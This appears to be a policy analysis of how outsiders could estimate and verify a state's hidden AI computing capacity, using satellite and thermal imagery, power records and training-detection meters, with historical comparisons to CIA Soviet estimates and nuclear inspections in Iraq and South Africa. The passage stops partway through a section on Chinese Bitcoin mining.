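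> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

> chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The last two overheads cover the memory, networking and other hardware around the AI chips. Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 for these two overheads for many servers. With that factor, 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power would support about 48,000 chips rated at 1,200 watts each. If each chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, like the Blackwells at Abilene, they would count as about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

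Every step adds error, starting with identifying the cooling equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the mistake because that was far too much for a building of that size. A smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

Even when the type of cooling unit is identified correctly, product specifications allow the true cooling capacity to be anywhere between half and twice the estimate. Actual errors have been smaller. The model estimated 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, within 1 per cent of the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had other reference values, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of them. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers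 had adjusted it to fit the reference data. They expect 80 per cent of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data center. Epoch AI usually infers the model from its chip ownership data, which show what the owner was buying a few months earlier. A military command has no such purchase history, and the choice of chip greatly affects how much computing power a site gets from each megawatt. Epoch AI currently estimates that Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 818,000 H100-equivalents on 1,037 MW of IT power, or about 790 per megawatt, while Abilene has 1,019,000 on 824 MW, or about 1,240 per megawatt.

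Suppose a verifier estimates that a military site has 100 MW of IT power but doesn't know which chips it uses. The true power is probably between 71 and 140 MW, and the chips could resemble those at either American site. The site could then hold from 56,000 to 173,000 H100-equivalents. Older or less efficient chips would lower the bottom of the range.

Documents can narrow the estimate. Epoch AI had six sources, including company reports, for the power of each building at Abilene. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Analysts would rarely find that many sources for a secret site.

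As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its map covers 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The earlier figure of 15 per cent, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, dates from November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Part of the increase may reflect new construction, since very large new sites are the easiest to find.

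Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a news report, company announcement or database, and then uses satellite images to find its exact location and measure it, so the 46 per cent is not a detection rate for satellites. For example, its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched the county for buildings like Amazon's others. They also find some sites by chance, as when a search for one of Meta's sites in Ohio turned up others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. But all of these companies advertise their expansion and apply for permits. The map covers mostly American sites, and governments elsewhere often publish fewer permits.

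Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon is a major supplier of classified computing to the US government, so a Chinese verifier would have particular reason to want an estimate of the computing inside. Epoch AI expects this building design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

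### Ajman and Colossus

Images are better at checking a claim about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) compared official statements with images of two data centres. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's map, so the study is not fully independent of that project.

The first site was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna was building a 100 MW data centre with 20 halls. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supported this, showing a perimeter and disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and in late August part of the eastern end was still bare foundation.

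According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The images therefore show that the work was less advanced than most readers of the press release would have assumed, but they don't prove that the company lied. The evidence about the schedule is clearer. Khazna first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, which the images made implausible, and later gave December 2026 for the first phase.

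The second site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third appeared about as large as the second, so the study inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcement of another 150 MW. Epoch AI's cooling model was less precise here, giving a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published expected capacity of 300 MW.

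Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show chips, but replies that they can independently confirm construction progress and visible equipment and support broad estimates of capacity. Its evidence does not refute Heim and Pilz on the narrower question of chips. The substation estimate worked because a utility had labelled a similar substation, and the Federation also considers images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres or tracking activity at finished ones.

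Satellite images are most useful for checking state computing after a government has declared something. A verifier could use them to check whether a declared building exists and whether it was ready by the declared date, as easily in Zhengzhou as in Memphis. The images would be a poor way to tell whether the building holds 30,000 chips or 60,000.

### What heat adds

The best-documented uses of thermal images concern power equipment. In April 2025, an environmental group commissioned a flight over xAI's Colossus data centre, and its thermal images indicated that 33 of 35 gas turbines were giving off heat, although xAI had sought permits for only 15 (Gas Outlook). xAI placed turbines for a second data centre, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The news organisation Floodlight filmed xAI's turbines with a thermal drone in January 2026 (*'A different set of rules'*),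 and DroneXL (2026) puts the number running at Southaven at 15 or more. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* reports that the same technique showed at least 45 of 62 generators running at a partly built AI data centre in New Jersey.

The number of running turbines gives a rough estimate of power supply. Earthjustice counted at least 27 turbines at Southaven with a combined capacity of 495 MW, or about 18 MW each. The 15 that were running would supply about 275 MW at full output. An optical image would have supported the larger figure, so the thermal image lowers the estimate by almost half, though it doesn't show how much power each turbine was producing.

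All of these counts came from aircraft or drones. Satellites are further away, and their thermal images are much coarser. Landsat, the American earth-observation programme, has a thermal sensor with a resolution of 100 metres, which processing can refine to 30. In an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, journalists at Amenaza Roboto used Landsat to show that a data centre with a maximum capacity of 12 MW was warmer than its surroundings. That capacity is close to the smallest that interests a verifier, but the journalists already knew where the building was, so their result does not show that Landsat could find a data centre whose location is unknown.

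A much larger study compared surface temperatures around more than 6,000 data centres and found an average rise of about 2 °C, according to Fortune (2026). Independent experts objected that builders also replace soil and plants with roofs and paving, which warm up in the sun whether or not there are computers inside, Particle News reports. This weakens the study's support for thermal searches. A comparison with new warehouses of the same size would be a better test, because a verifier needs to tell data centres from warehouses.

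The British company SatVu now sells finer thermal images, taken by a satellite launched in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that such images can reveal when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before any public announcement. This claim needs independent testing because SatVu sells the images. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of operating data centres as a subject for future research. None of the studies above measured how many data centres a thermal search would find, how many it would miss or how often it would mistake something else for a data centre.

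Heat images could cause false alarms, because a verifier could not tell a Bitcoin mine from an AI site by heat alone. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image, published by SatVu, of heat escaping from a data centre in Rockdale, Texas. Rockdale has a Bitcoin mine that uses about 700 MW, as much as a very large AI site.

### How small a site can escape notice

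The detection floor is the smallest facility that a method finds reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate it for four sizes of site, assuming that nobody is trying to hide them:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Satellite images | Aerial images | Utility records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Work | Work | Partly work |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Fail | Partly work | Partly work |
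| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Sites are harder to spot from outside at 1,000 H100-equivalents than at 10,000 because they use different cooling equipment. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of around 2,000 square metres, where a group of towers would be conspicuous, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the owner would probably install air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

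This reasoning is sound for sites that use cooling towers, but not all large sites do. Abilene uses air-cooled chillers, but it has so many that it can still be identified. Amazon's standard building is harder to identify because it can hold well over 10,000 chips without obvious fans.

The main empirical support comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten report these results without the number of sites tested. If the sample had 20 sites above 10 MW, finding all of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 100 such sites, the limit would be about 3 per cent.

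The largest of the four missed sites was 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show whether sites between 3.2 and 10 MW can be detected, and the true floor could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A search of a whole country would also need a very low false-alarm rate. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million large buildings, analysts would have 10,000 buildings to rule out.

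Electricity records also make it hard to single out AI data centres, because many other sites have similar loads. A steady 10 MW load stands out from ordinary customers, but Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide were above that size, which is probably an undercount. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A 0.1 MW load is comparable to those of millions of commercial customers. The records are more useful in combination with images, since a building that looks ordinary may use an unusually large amount of electricity.

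Deliberate concealment and spreading training over several sites both raise the minimum amount of computing that can be detected from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that even a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents could stay hidden.

### How much training fits at the floor

A site with 10,000 H100s is near the bottom of what satellites can reliably find. If its chips run for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they perform:

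> 10,000 × 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is three times the EU's notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It is less than a third of the 10^26 FLOP at which Executive Order 14110, a former American rule, required developers to report a model (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*).

Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in several proposed agreements, some higher and some lower. The treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Two other proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, would require a licence above 10^25 and ban training above 10^27. The table shows how long sites of three sizes would take to reach each threshold, at the same 40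 per cent.

| Training threshold | Rule | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring in the draft treaty | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in the draft treaty | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU notification; licences in two proposals | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | Former US reporting rule | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
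| 10^27 FLOP | Ban in two proposals | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |

Satellites are therefore a reasonable check on a limit of 10^27 but a poor one on a limit of 10^24. A site with 1,000 H100s is probably too small to identify in a satellite search, yet it could break the draft treaty's 10^24 limit in a month. A limit of 10^25 is in between, because the same site would need most of a year to reach it.

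Some of the proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence at 10^17 FLOP per second and set a maximum of 10^19. If these refer to 16-bit arithmetic, they correspond to about 100 and 10,000 H100s. Aguirre's limits are ten times higher. In both proposals, a cluster at the absolute limit would be at or above the smallest size detectable in satellite images, and one at the licensing threshold would be well below it. Satellites could help to enforce the absolute limits, but they would be unlikely to reveal a small unlicensed cluster run by a government.

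The detection floor is a quantity of heat, so the amount of computing that fits under it grows as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Google's Omaha site, for example, has an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. The site's average would rise from about 840 to about 2,290 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

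At the first rate, a site with 10 MW of IT power could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. At the second, it could perform 7 × 10^25 without any change to its cooling plant, and it would pass 10^26 in a little over four months. A verifier trying to keep finding every site capable of a given training run would have to find smaller sites each year.

### When the site is on state land

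The researchers above drew on permits, a public utility's substation labels, and activists' flights over the turbines. A government can withhold all of this for its own sites by closing the records and keeping aircraft and drones out of the airspace, which would rule out the most detailed thermal images. Satellites can still pass overhead without permission, so China and the United States could photograph each other's bases.

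Generating power on the site, as the US Army wants developers on its bases to do, would add to the visible evidence. A plant that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off about 200 MW of heat for every 100 MW of electricity it supplies. The chips turn that 100 MW into heat too, so the whole site would release about three times as much heat as one powered by the grid.

Gas turbines also need a fuel supply and are hard to hide. At Southaven, black fabric covers the fence around xAI's power plant, but Scientific American reports that the metal stacks rise above it, hot exhaust shimmers over the stacks and a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle the noise. If the plant is away from the data centre, as it is there, a verifier may be able to follow transmission lines from one to the other.

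Scher and Thiergart note that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, while 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A navy could in principle power a very large cluster without a gas pipeline or grid connection, but the reactor would still have to release its waste heat into water or air.

On a military base, the verifier's main difficulty may be working out where the heat comes from. A large base already has workshops, heating plants and perhaps its own power station, so an extra 10 MW would be a small part of the total. A 100 MW cluster would be much harder to mistake for routine activity. Images can narrow the list of suspicious buildings, and Baker and colleagues expect them to be most useful when combined with inspections.

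### Capacity is not purpose

Even a perfect estimate of a site's power use would not identify the chip model, and a state can replace old chips with new ones without changing the outside of the building.

Nor would the power show how much work the chips did. Kimpson and colleagues tested this under generous conditions, assuming that a verifier had a perfect meter on the machines and that the owner had really done all the work it declared. The difficulty is that the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. The verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced, which leaves a margin for undeclared work:

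> most undeclared work = (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ least energy per undeclared operation

From measurements on Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that in the worst case the meter's readings could not rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and hidden work could use a faster one. The worst case may not be achievable, but they also found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity. If the same share could be hidden on the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example, the hidden work over 90 days would be about 3 × 10^25 operations, as many as the entire training run.

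An electricity meter may be better at identifying the type of work. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Running a finished model for many users produces a less regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre and looked for this rhythm with a meter that took at least two readings a second. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With the most successful disguise they tried, 13 per cent of runs went undetected for a day. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed for the same result.

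These detection rates come from simulated power data, and the team has not checked its model of ordinary use against real measurements. The meter would also have to be on the facility's power supply, which a government would allow only under an agreement. Its readings show a repeating schedule, but some work other than training also has one, such as processing a large batch of documents with a finished model.

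Measurements from outside cannot show what the owner is training. A program that predicts protein shapes and a general-purpose model that can act as an autonomous agent may run on the same chips, which alternate between calculating and exchanging data in the same pattern. If an agreement allowed the first and banned the second, a verifier outside the fence could estimate whether a site was large enough to violate the agreement, but could not tell from physical signals which of the two it was training.

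## How earlier hidden state programmes were estimated

Governments and inspectors have had to measure hidden state activity without commercial records before. Nobody can yet say how accurate estimates of secret AI computing are, because no government has released its records for comparison. For several older programmes, at least part of the truth came out later, so the original estimates can be checked.

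### Pricing the Soviet armed forces

The Soviet government published one figure a year for defence, and Western analysts thought it far too low. The CIA built its own estimate item by item:

> spending = number of each weapon × its price, added up over all weapons, plus pay, upkeep, construction and research

Analysts counted Soviet military items using satellite photographs and other intelligence, then priced them in both dollars and roubles. The dollar price was what an American manufacturer would have charged, so the Pentagon could use it to compare the two militaries. Rouble prices reflected what the items cost the Soviet economy and showed how heavy a burden defence was.

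In May 1976 the CIA published new rouble estimates after obtaining what it called "an unusually large body of new information". The figures in the table come from Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, a history of the agency's work.

| | Estimate a year earlier | Estimate of May 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 | 29 billion roubles | 40–50 billion |
| Spending in 1975 | 34 billion roubles | 55–60 billion |
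| Annual growth | 3 per cent | 4–5 per cent |
| Share of national product | under 8 per cent | 11–13 per cent |

The CIA's rouble estimate of Soviet defence spending for 1975 rose by 62 to 76 per cent. About 90 per cent of the increase came from better knowledge of Soviet prices and costs, and very little from weapons that the CIA had missed. Its dollar estimates hardly changed. The Soviet Union had roughly the forces that the CIA thought it had, but was paying much more for them than the CIA had estimated.

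Counting proved more reliable because a satellite can photograph a submarine, and a second method can check the count. Soviet planners set the rouble price, and it existed only in Soviet ledgers, so it did not have to match any price an outsider could observe. Some officials had suspected the error. In a paper, the US Department of Defense (1975) judged that defence probably took 10 to 20 per cent of Soviet output, compared with 6 to 8 per cent in earlier CIA studies. The department was right about the direction of the error, but its range was so wide that it would have been hard to prove wrong.

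The revised share held up reasonably well. Ten years later the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at 12 to 14 per cent for the early 1970s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. But no true figure was ever accepted. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev gave the defence budget as 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the previous official number, but Western analysts thought that was also too low.

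A verifier who estimates the number of chips from a budget is doing the CIA's calculation in reverse, so an error in the assumed price causes an error in the count. Someone who had the true Soviet budget in 1975 and divided it by the CIA's prices at the time would have overestimated the number of Soviet weapons by more than half. Chips are easier to price than submarines because companies sell them on an open market. Still, the lesson from 1976 is to count the hardware first wherever possible and use the budget only as a check.

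The physical estimates were also flawed because analysts carried old trends forward. Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing around 1975. As late as 1981, a CIA study that drew on more than 40 research projects still concluded that military spending would have to keep rising, because so many weapons programmes were under way. Other assessments of the period assumed growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year. The agency noticed the plateau when it re-examined its figures in 1982, and published the finding in 1983. If analysts assume annual growth of 4.5 per cent in something that stays flat, their figure is 36 per cent too high after seven years. Estimates of Chinese computing could be wrong in the same way if analysts assume that smuggling has continued at last year's rate.

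Noren reports that correcting the figure also met a great deal of resistance from senior people in the CIA and the Department of Defense, since President Reagan's military build-up was gathering speed. The CIA never issued a draft paper arguing that the slowdown had been part of the Soviet economic plan. An official estimate of a rival's secret computing would face similar pressure to suit current policy, whether in Washington or Beijing.

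Estimates based on a bottleneck can be too low, as the CIA's forecast of Soviet oil output was. In 1977 the agency predicted that production would peak at 550 to 600 million tonnes a year, no later than the early 1980s, and then fall sharply. Production reached 616 million tonnes in 1983 and, after a dip, 624 million in 1987. The CIA correctly identified the industry's problems but underestimated the reserves and the government's willingness to move resources to Siberia in the middle of a five-year plan. Forecasts that memory supply will limit Chinese chip output depend on a similar assumption about how much a government will spend to remove a bottleneck.

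### Reading the Urals electricity grid

In the 1950s the United States wanted to know how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching for bombs. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. The method then in use, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and uses a lot of electricity. For a given technology, a plant's output is proportional to the power it uses, so the CIA tried to measure the Soviet plants' power use.

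Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, a once-secret article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how an engineer named Charles Reeves estimated the electricity supplied to atomic sites. The agency was trying two approaches. Its economists estimated all the electricity generated in the region and subtracted ordinary consumption, which is the same reasoning as a chip balance. Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's power supply, traced the lines that fed each site. Managers doubted that either approach would work.

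In August 1958 Reeves found a photograph in *Ogonyok*, a popular Soviet magazine, of the control room for the Urals grid. A diagram of the whole network covered one wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges. Reeves recognised one hydroelectric station from the pattern of its transmission lines, which a Soviet trade journal had printed. A British delegation had counted five generators at one power station and eight at another, and he found panels with five and eight dots in the right places. He could then use these three stations to identify the neighbouring panels.

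The work took Reeves about five months. He used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations, about 25 local photographs, and pictures from reconnaissance balloons. One problem was a missing high-voltage line that supposedly ran to the city of Sverdlovsk. A Soviet book celebrating forty years of electricity in the Urals gave the line's length as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and found that the distance ended at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant.

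In April 1959 he estimated the plant's supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 per cent. In July an American U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and analysts concluded that his estimate was about 10 per cent too high, which implies roughly 910 megawatts and is within his stated range. The U-2 figure was also an estimate, so this compared two American methods rather than checking either against metered supply. He had also estimated 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 per cent, for the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym, but clouds hid it from the plane.

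An error of 10 per cent is smaller than that of most modern satellite estimates of data centres, which Epoch AI expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure in four cases out of five. Reeves had advantages that a verifier of AI computing may lack. He already knew where the atomic sites were, or at least where to look, and a load of 1,000 megawatts needed many large power lines (he counted ten). Soviet censors controlled what authors wrote about the atomic programme but let through details of generators and line lengths, because engineers and local officials wanted credit for them. China's announcements of computing clusters come from a similar wish for credit, and small details in them may be more useful than the headline total.

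### The same building with different machines inside

American intelligence estimated how much electricity the Soviet diffusion plants used in order to estimate how much bomb material they produced. By 1965 its electricity figures were reasonable but its uranium figures were very uncertain, according to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. Converting electricity use into uranium output required the plants' efficiency, which analysts could not determine from photographs.

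The Soviet Union was also starting to use centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it as a gas and need far less electricity than diffusion. A pilot centrifuge plant began work in 1957 at Novouralsk, the site the CIA called Verkh-Neyvinsk, so it was already running when Reeves made his estimate. An industrial complex followed between 1962 and 1964. In a July 1964 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large.

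Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, reports that engineers set up the first industrial centrifuges in part of a diffusion building and later filled the old diffusion halls with them in stacked layers. The buildings may therefore have looked much the same from outside. The switch to centrifuges was not complete until about 1990. By then the electricity used for enrichment had fallen about tenfold while capacity had grown two to three times. Output per megawatt was therefore 20 to 30 times higher, and an analyst still using the old ratio of capacity to electricity would have underestimated capacity by the same factor.

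AI computing goes through an equivalent change without any new technology on that scale, because performance per watt rises about 27 times in seven years at the 1.6-fold yearly growth given earlier. A verifier who measured a hall's power perfectly but assumed the wrong generation of chips would repeat the mistake of 1964. The error would probably be smaller, since chip makers advertise the efficiency of each new model, whereas the Soviet government kept its centrifuges secret. When an Austrian engineer who had worked on them went home and patented the design, Soviet officials chose not to object, to avoid revealing that they used it.

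Efficient machines also make small sites possible. According to a declassified American study published by the National Security Archive (2022), a small secret centrifuge plant able to supply a few weapons would need only about 3 megawatts. That is less than a three-hundredth of the Verkh-Neyvinsk load, and well below the smallest load satellites can detect. The same power would run about 2,100 H100s, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in four and a half months.

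Soviet planners tried to hide heat as well. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, asked to move the first plutonium complex to a lake shore because cooling towers would give off conspicuous steam. Wasil and colleagues list the same method, putting waste heat into a large body of water, as a way to hide a data centre from thermal sensors. By 1965 American intelligence had still identified every Soviet centre that made bomb material, including this one. It seems to have missed some institutes and factories that made non-nuclear parts for warheads, because from above they looked like other institutes and factories.

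### Iraq passed its inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iraq had signed. It checked that states had not diverted their declared material to weapons. In November 1991 the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the agency's reports on Iraq's declared sites had shown no significant diversion, but that Iraq had evaded the system (Hansard, 1991).

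Iraq had been building a complete weapons programme, from extracting uranium to designing the bomb. Every part of it began at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad that inspectors were already visiting. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from an American national laboratory, former inspectors recall that they had access to four locations at the site, which had hundreds of buildings behind earth banks more than 30 metres high. They came twice a year, in April and November, and Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work between visits. The IAEA knew only what it learned from those visits, according to Thome (1992), who was on the team that went in after the Gulf War.

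It makes little sense to give this error as a percentage, because the inspections were correct about the declared material and produced no estimate of anything else. Governments took this result as reassurance about the whole country. A verifier who confirmed every chip-hour at a state's declared data centres could cause the same misunderstanding.

Iraq was pursuing two ways of enriching uranium, and outsiders could have learned far more about one than the other. The centrifuge programme needed parts that Iraq could not make, so its agents shopped for them abroad, leaving so many traces that published sources in the late 1980s clearly pointed to the programme. According to an IAEA article, the agency would have known more about Iraq's intentions if it could have combined such sources with information from other states. The other programme separated uranium with large magnets, a method the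 United States had used in the Second World War. Iraq built almost all of it at home and made secrecy the priority, and hardly anyone outside the core group seems to have known about it. In 1991, inspectors brought back photographs of an unexplained plant at Tarmiya, and a veteran of the American wartime project recognised the layout.

The magnet method was obsolete and inefficient, which is one reason nobody was looking for it. Iraq accepted the inefficiency so that it would not depend on foreign sellers. A state could do the same with AI by using large numbers of slower domestic chips. They would use more electricity, which would make the computing easier to detect, but they would not appear in foreign sales records.

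### Material unaccounted for, and what South Africa's logbooks added

Nuclear inspectors have a formal name for the gap in a balance. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is what the books say should be present minus what the inspectors measure:

> MUF = opening stock + material received − material shipped out − closing stock

MUF is almost never zero, even when nobody has diverted material. Some material sticks to the inside of pipes, and every weighing and chemical analysis has an error. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard deviation, σ, which combines those measurement errors. The IAEA expects σ to be about 0.2 per cent of the material handled at a uranium enrichment plant and about 1 per cent of the plutonium at a plant that extracts it from used fuel.

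One per cent sounds small. Suppose an extraction plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, which makes σ 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. If errors follow the usual bell curve and the inspectors accept a false alarm one year in twenty, they must ignore any MUF below 1.65σ, or 132 kilograms. A thief would have to take about twice that before the annual balance had a 95 per cent chance of raising the alarm:

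> loss detected with 95 per cent probability = (1.65 + 1.65) × σ ≈ 3.3 × 80 ≈ 260 kilograms

That is enough for more than 30 bombs. Inspectors therefore close the balance more often and add cameras and seals, so they don't depend on the arithmetic alone. The unexplained remainder in a count of AI chips corresponds to MUF, but the errors are far larger. The estimate of China's total stock given earlier, 1.4 to 2.7 million H100-equivalents, is uncertain by tens of per cent.

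South Africa was harder to check than an ordinary annual balance because the inspectors had to reconstruct about fifteen years. In September 1991 South Africa accepted full inspections and declared several hundred kilograms of enriched uranium. The inspectors needed to find out whether it had made more and kept some back. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the main plant had produced highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, with a break of almost two years for technical problems.

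The inspectors compared the amount of uranium-235 that had entered the plant with the amount that had left, and found an "apparent discrepancy". The likely cause was error in the figures for the waste, which South Africa's managers had never measured carefully because it was worth almost nothing to them. To make 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, a plant that leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste uses about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and discards 217. If the waste actually contained 0.32 per cent, the error would be 43 grams of uranium-235 for each kilogram of product. For a hypothetical output of 600 kilograms, it would be 26 kilograms, about the amount the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. The managers had calculated material unaccounted for (MUF) every year for their financial audits, but the inspectors set those figures aside as too uncertain.

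For AI chips, the equivalent of this waste is scrapped processors and idle hours. The balance depends on both, but an owner has little commercial reason to record either accurately.

The inspectors solved the problem by reconstructing how the plant had run instead of relying on the balance. South Africa had kept daily operating records since the mid-1970s, although the rules required only five years' worth. The records showed which parts of the plant had been working, the settings, what went in and out and, from 1980, how much electricity it used. Rich Hooper, the IAEA statistician responsible, recalls in the PNNL interviews that he worked through the records with a hand calculator and estimated how much the plant could reasonably have produced. He did not know the declared figure until he had finished, so it could not influence his estimate.

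South Africa let the inspectors sample the pages to check for forgery, and laboratories in several countries dated the ink and paper and agreed that the records were genuine, according to other interviews in the PNNL series. Hooper had not doubted it, because the records showed the habits of individual operators, which he thought nobody could fake over fifteen years. The inspectors could also ask the operators and scientists to explain oddities in the process. Three of the inspectors, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, wrote that the work had required extensive South African cooperation, including access to disused plants and the archives.

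The IAEA concluded in September 1992 that the declared stock was consistent with the records. It published no figure in kilograms for the discrepancy or the error in the reconstruction, so outsiders cannot tell how much material could have been missing without the team noticing. Later events gave no reason to think the declared quantity was false.

South Africa's 1991 declaration did not say that its uranium had been used for nuclear weapons, and neither did the IAEA's report, as Harvard's Belfer Center points out. President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that the country had built such weapons. According to Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, it had made seven devices and secretly dismantled them by 1991. The inspectors had visited the test range in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal shed that the air force said it used as a workshop. They reported no evidence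 that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. They were right that no test had taken place, but South Africa had drilled the shafts for one.

One of the team's leaders later said that the inspectors would have had to raise the matter themselves, because the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. The amount was suspicious even though the accounts were in order. An AI verifier could use the same argument if a weather bureau owned 50,000 training chips. The argument would not work for a large cloud company or a national laboratory, where almost any number of chips has a plausible use.

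An agreement on AI could easily copy one part of the South African case by requiring states to keep operating logs from the start, and for much longer than five years, even if they showed the logs to nobody at first. The logs would become useful if a state later decided to cooperate, as South Africa did.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

In May and June 2021 the Chinese government moved to shut down Bitcoin mining, which uses specialised computers in warehouses much like small data centres. Outsiders had a rare chance to track how a large amount of computing continued in secret, almost month by month.

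A mining machine repeats one simple calculation, called a hash, with different inputs until it finds an output below a target. The winner adds a block to the public record of Bitcoin payments and earns new coins. The network adjusts the difficulty about every two weeks to keep blocks about ten minutes apart, so anyone can work out how fast the world's miners are calculating:

> hashes per second ≈ difficulty × 2^32 ÷ average seconds between blocks

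In mid-May 2021 the difficulty was about 25 trillion, which gives around 180 billion billion hashes per second. By early July the speed had fallen by about half. The formula gives only the world total, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, used data from mining pools to locate the machines. Most miners join a pool to share their winnings, and each machine connects to the pool from an internet address that indicates a country.

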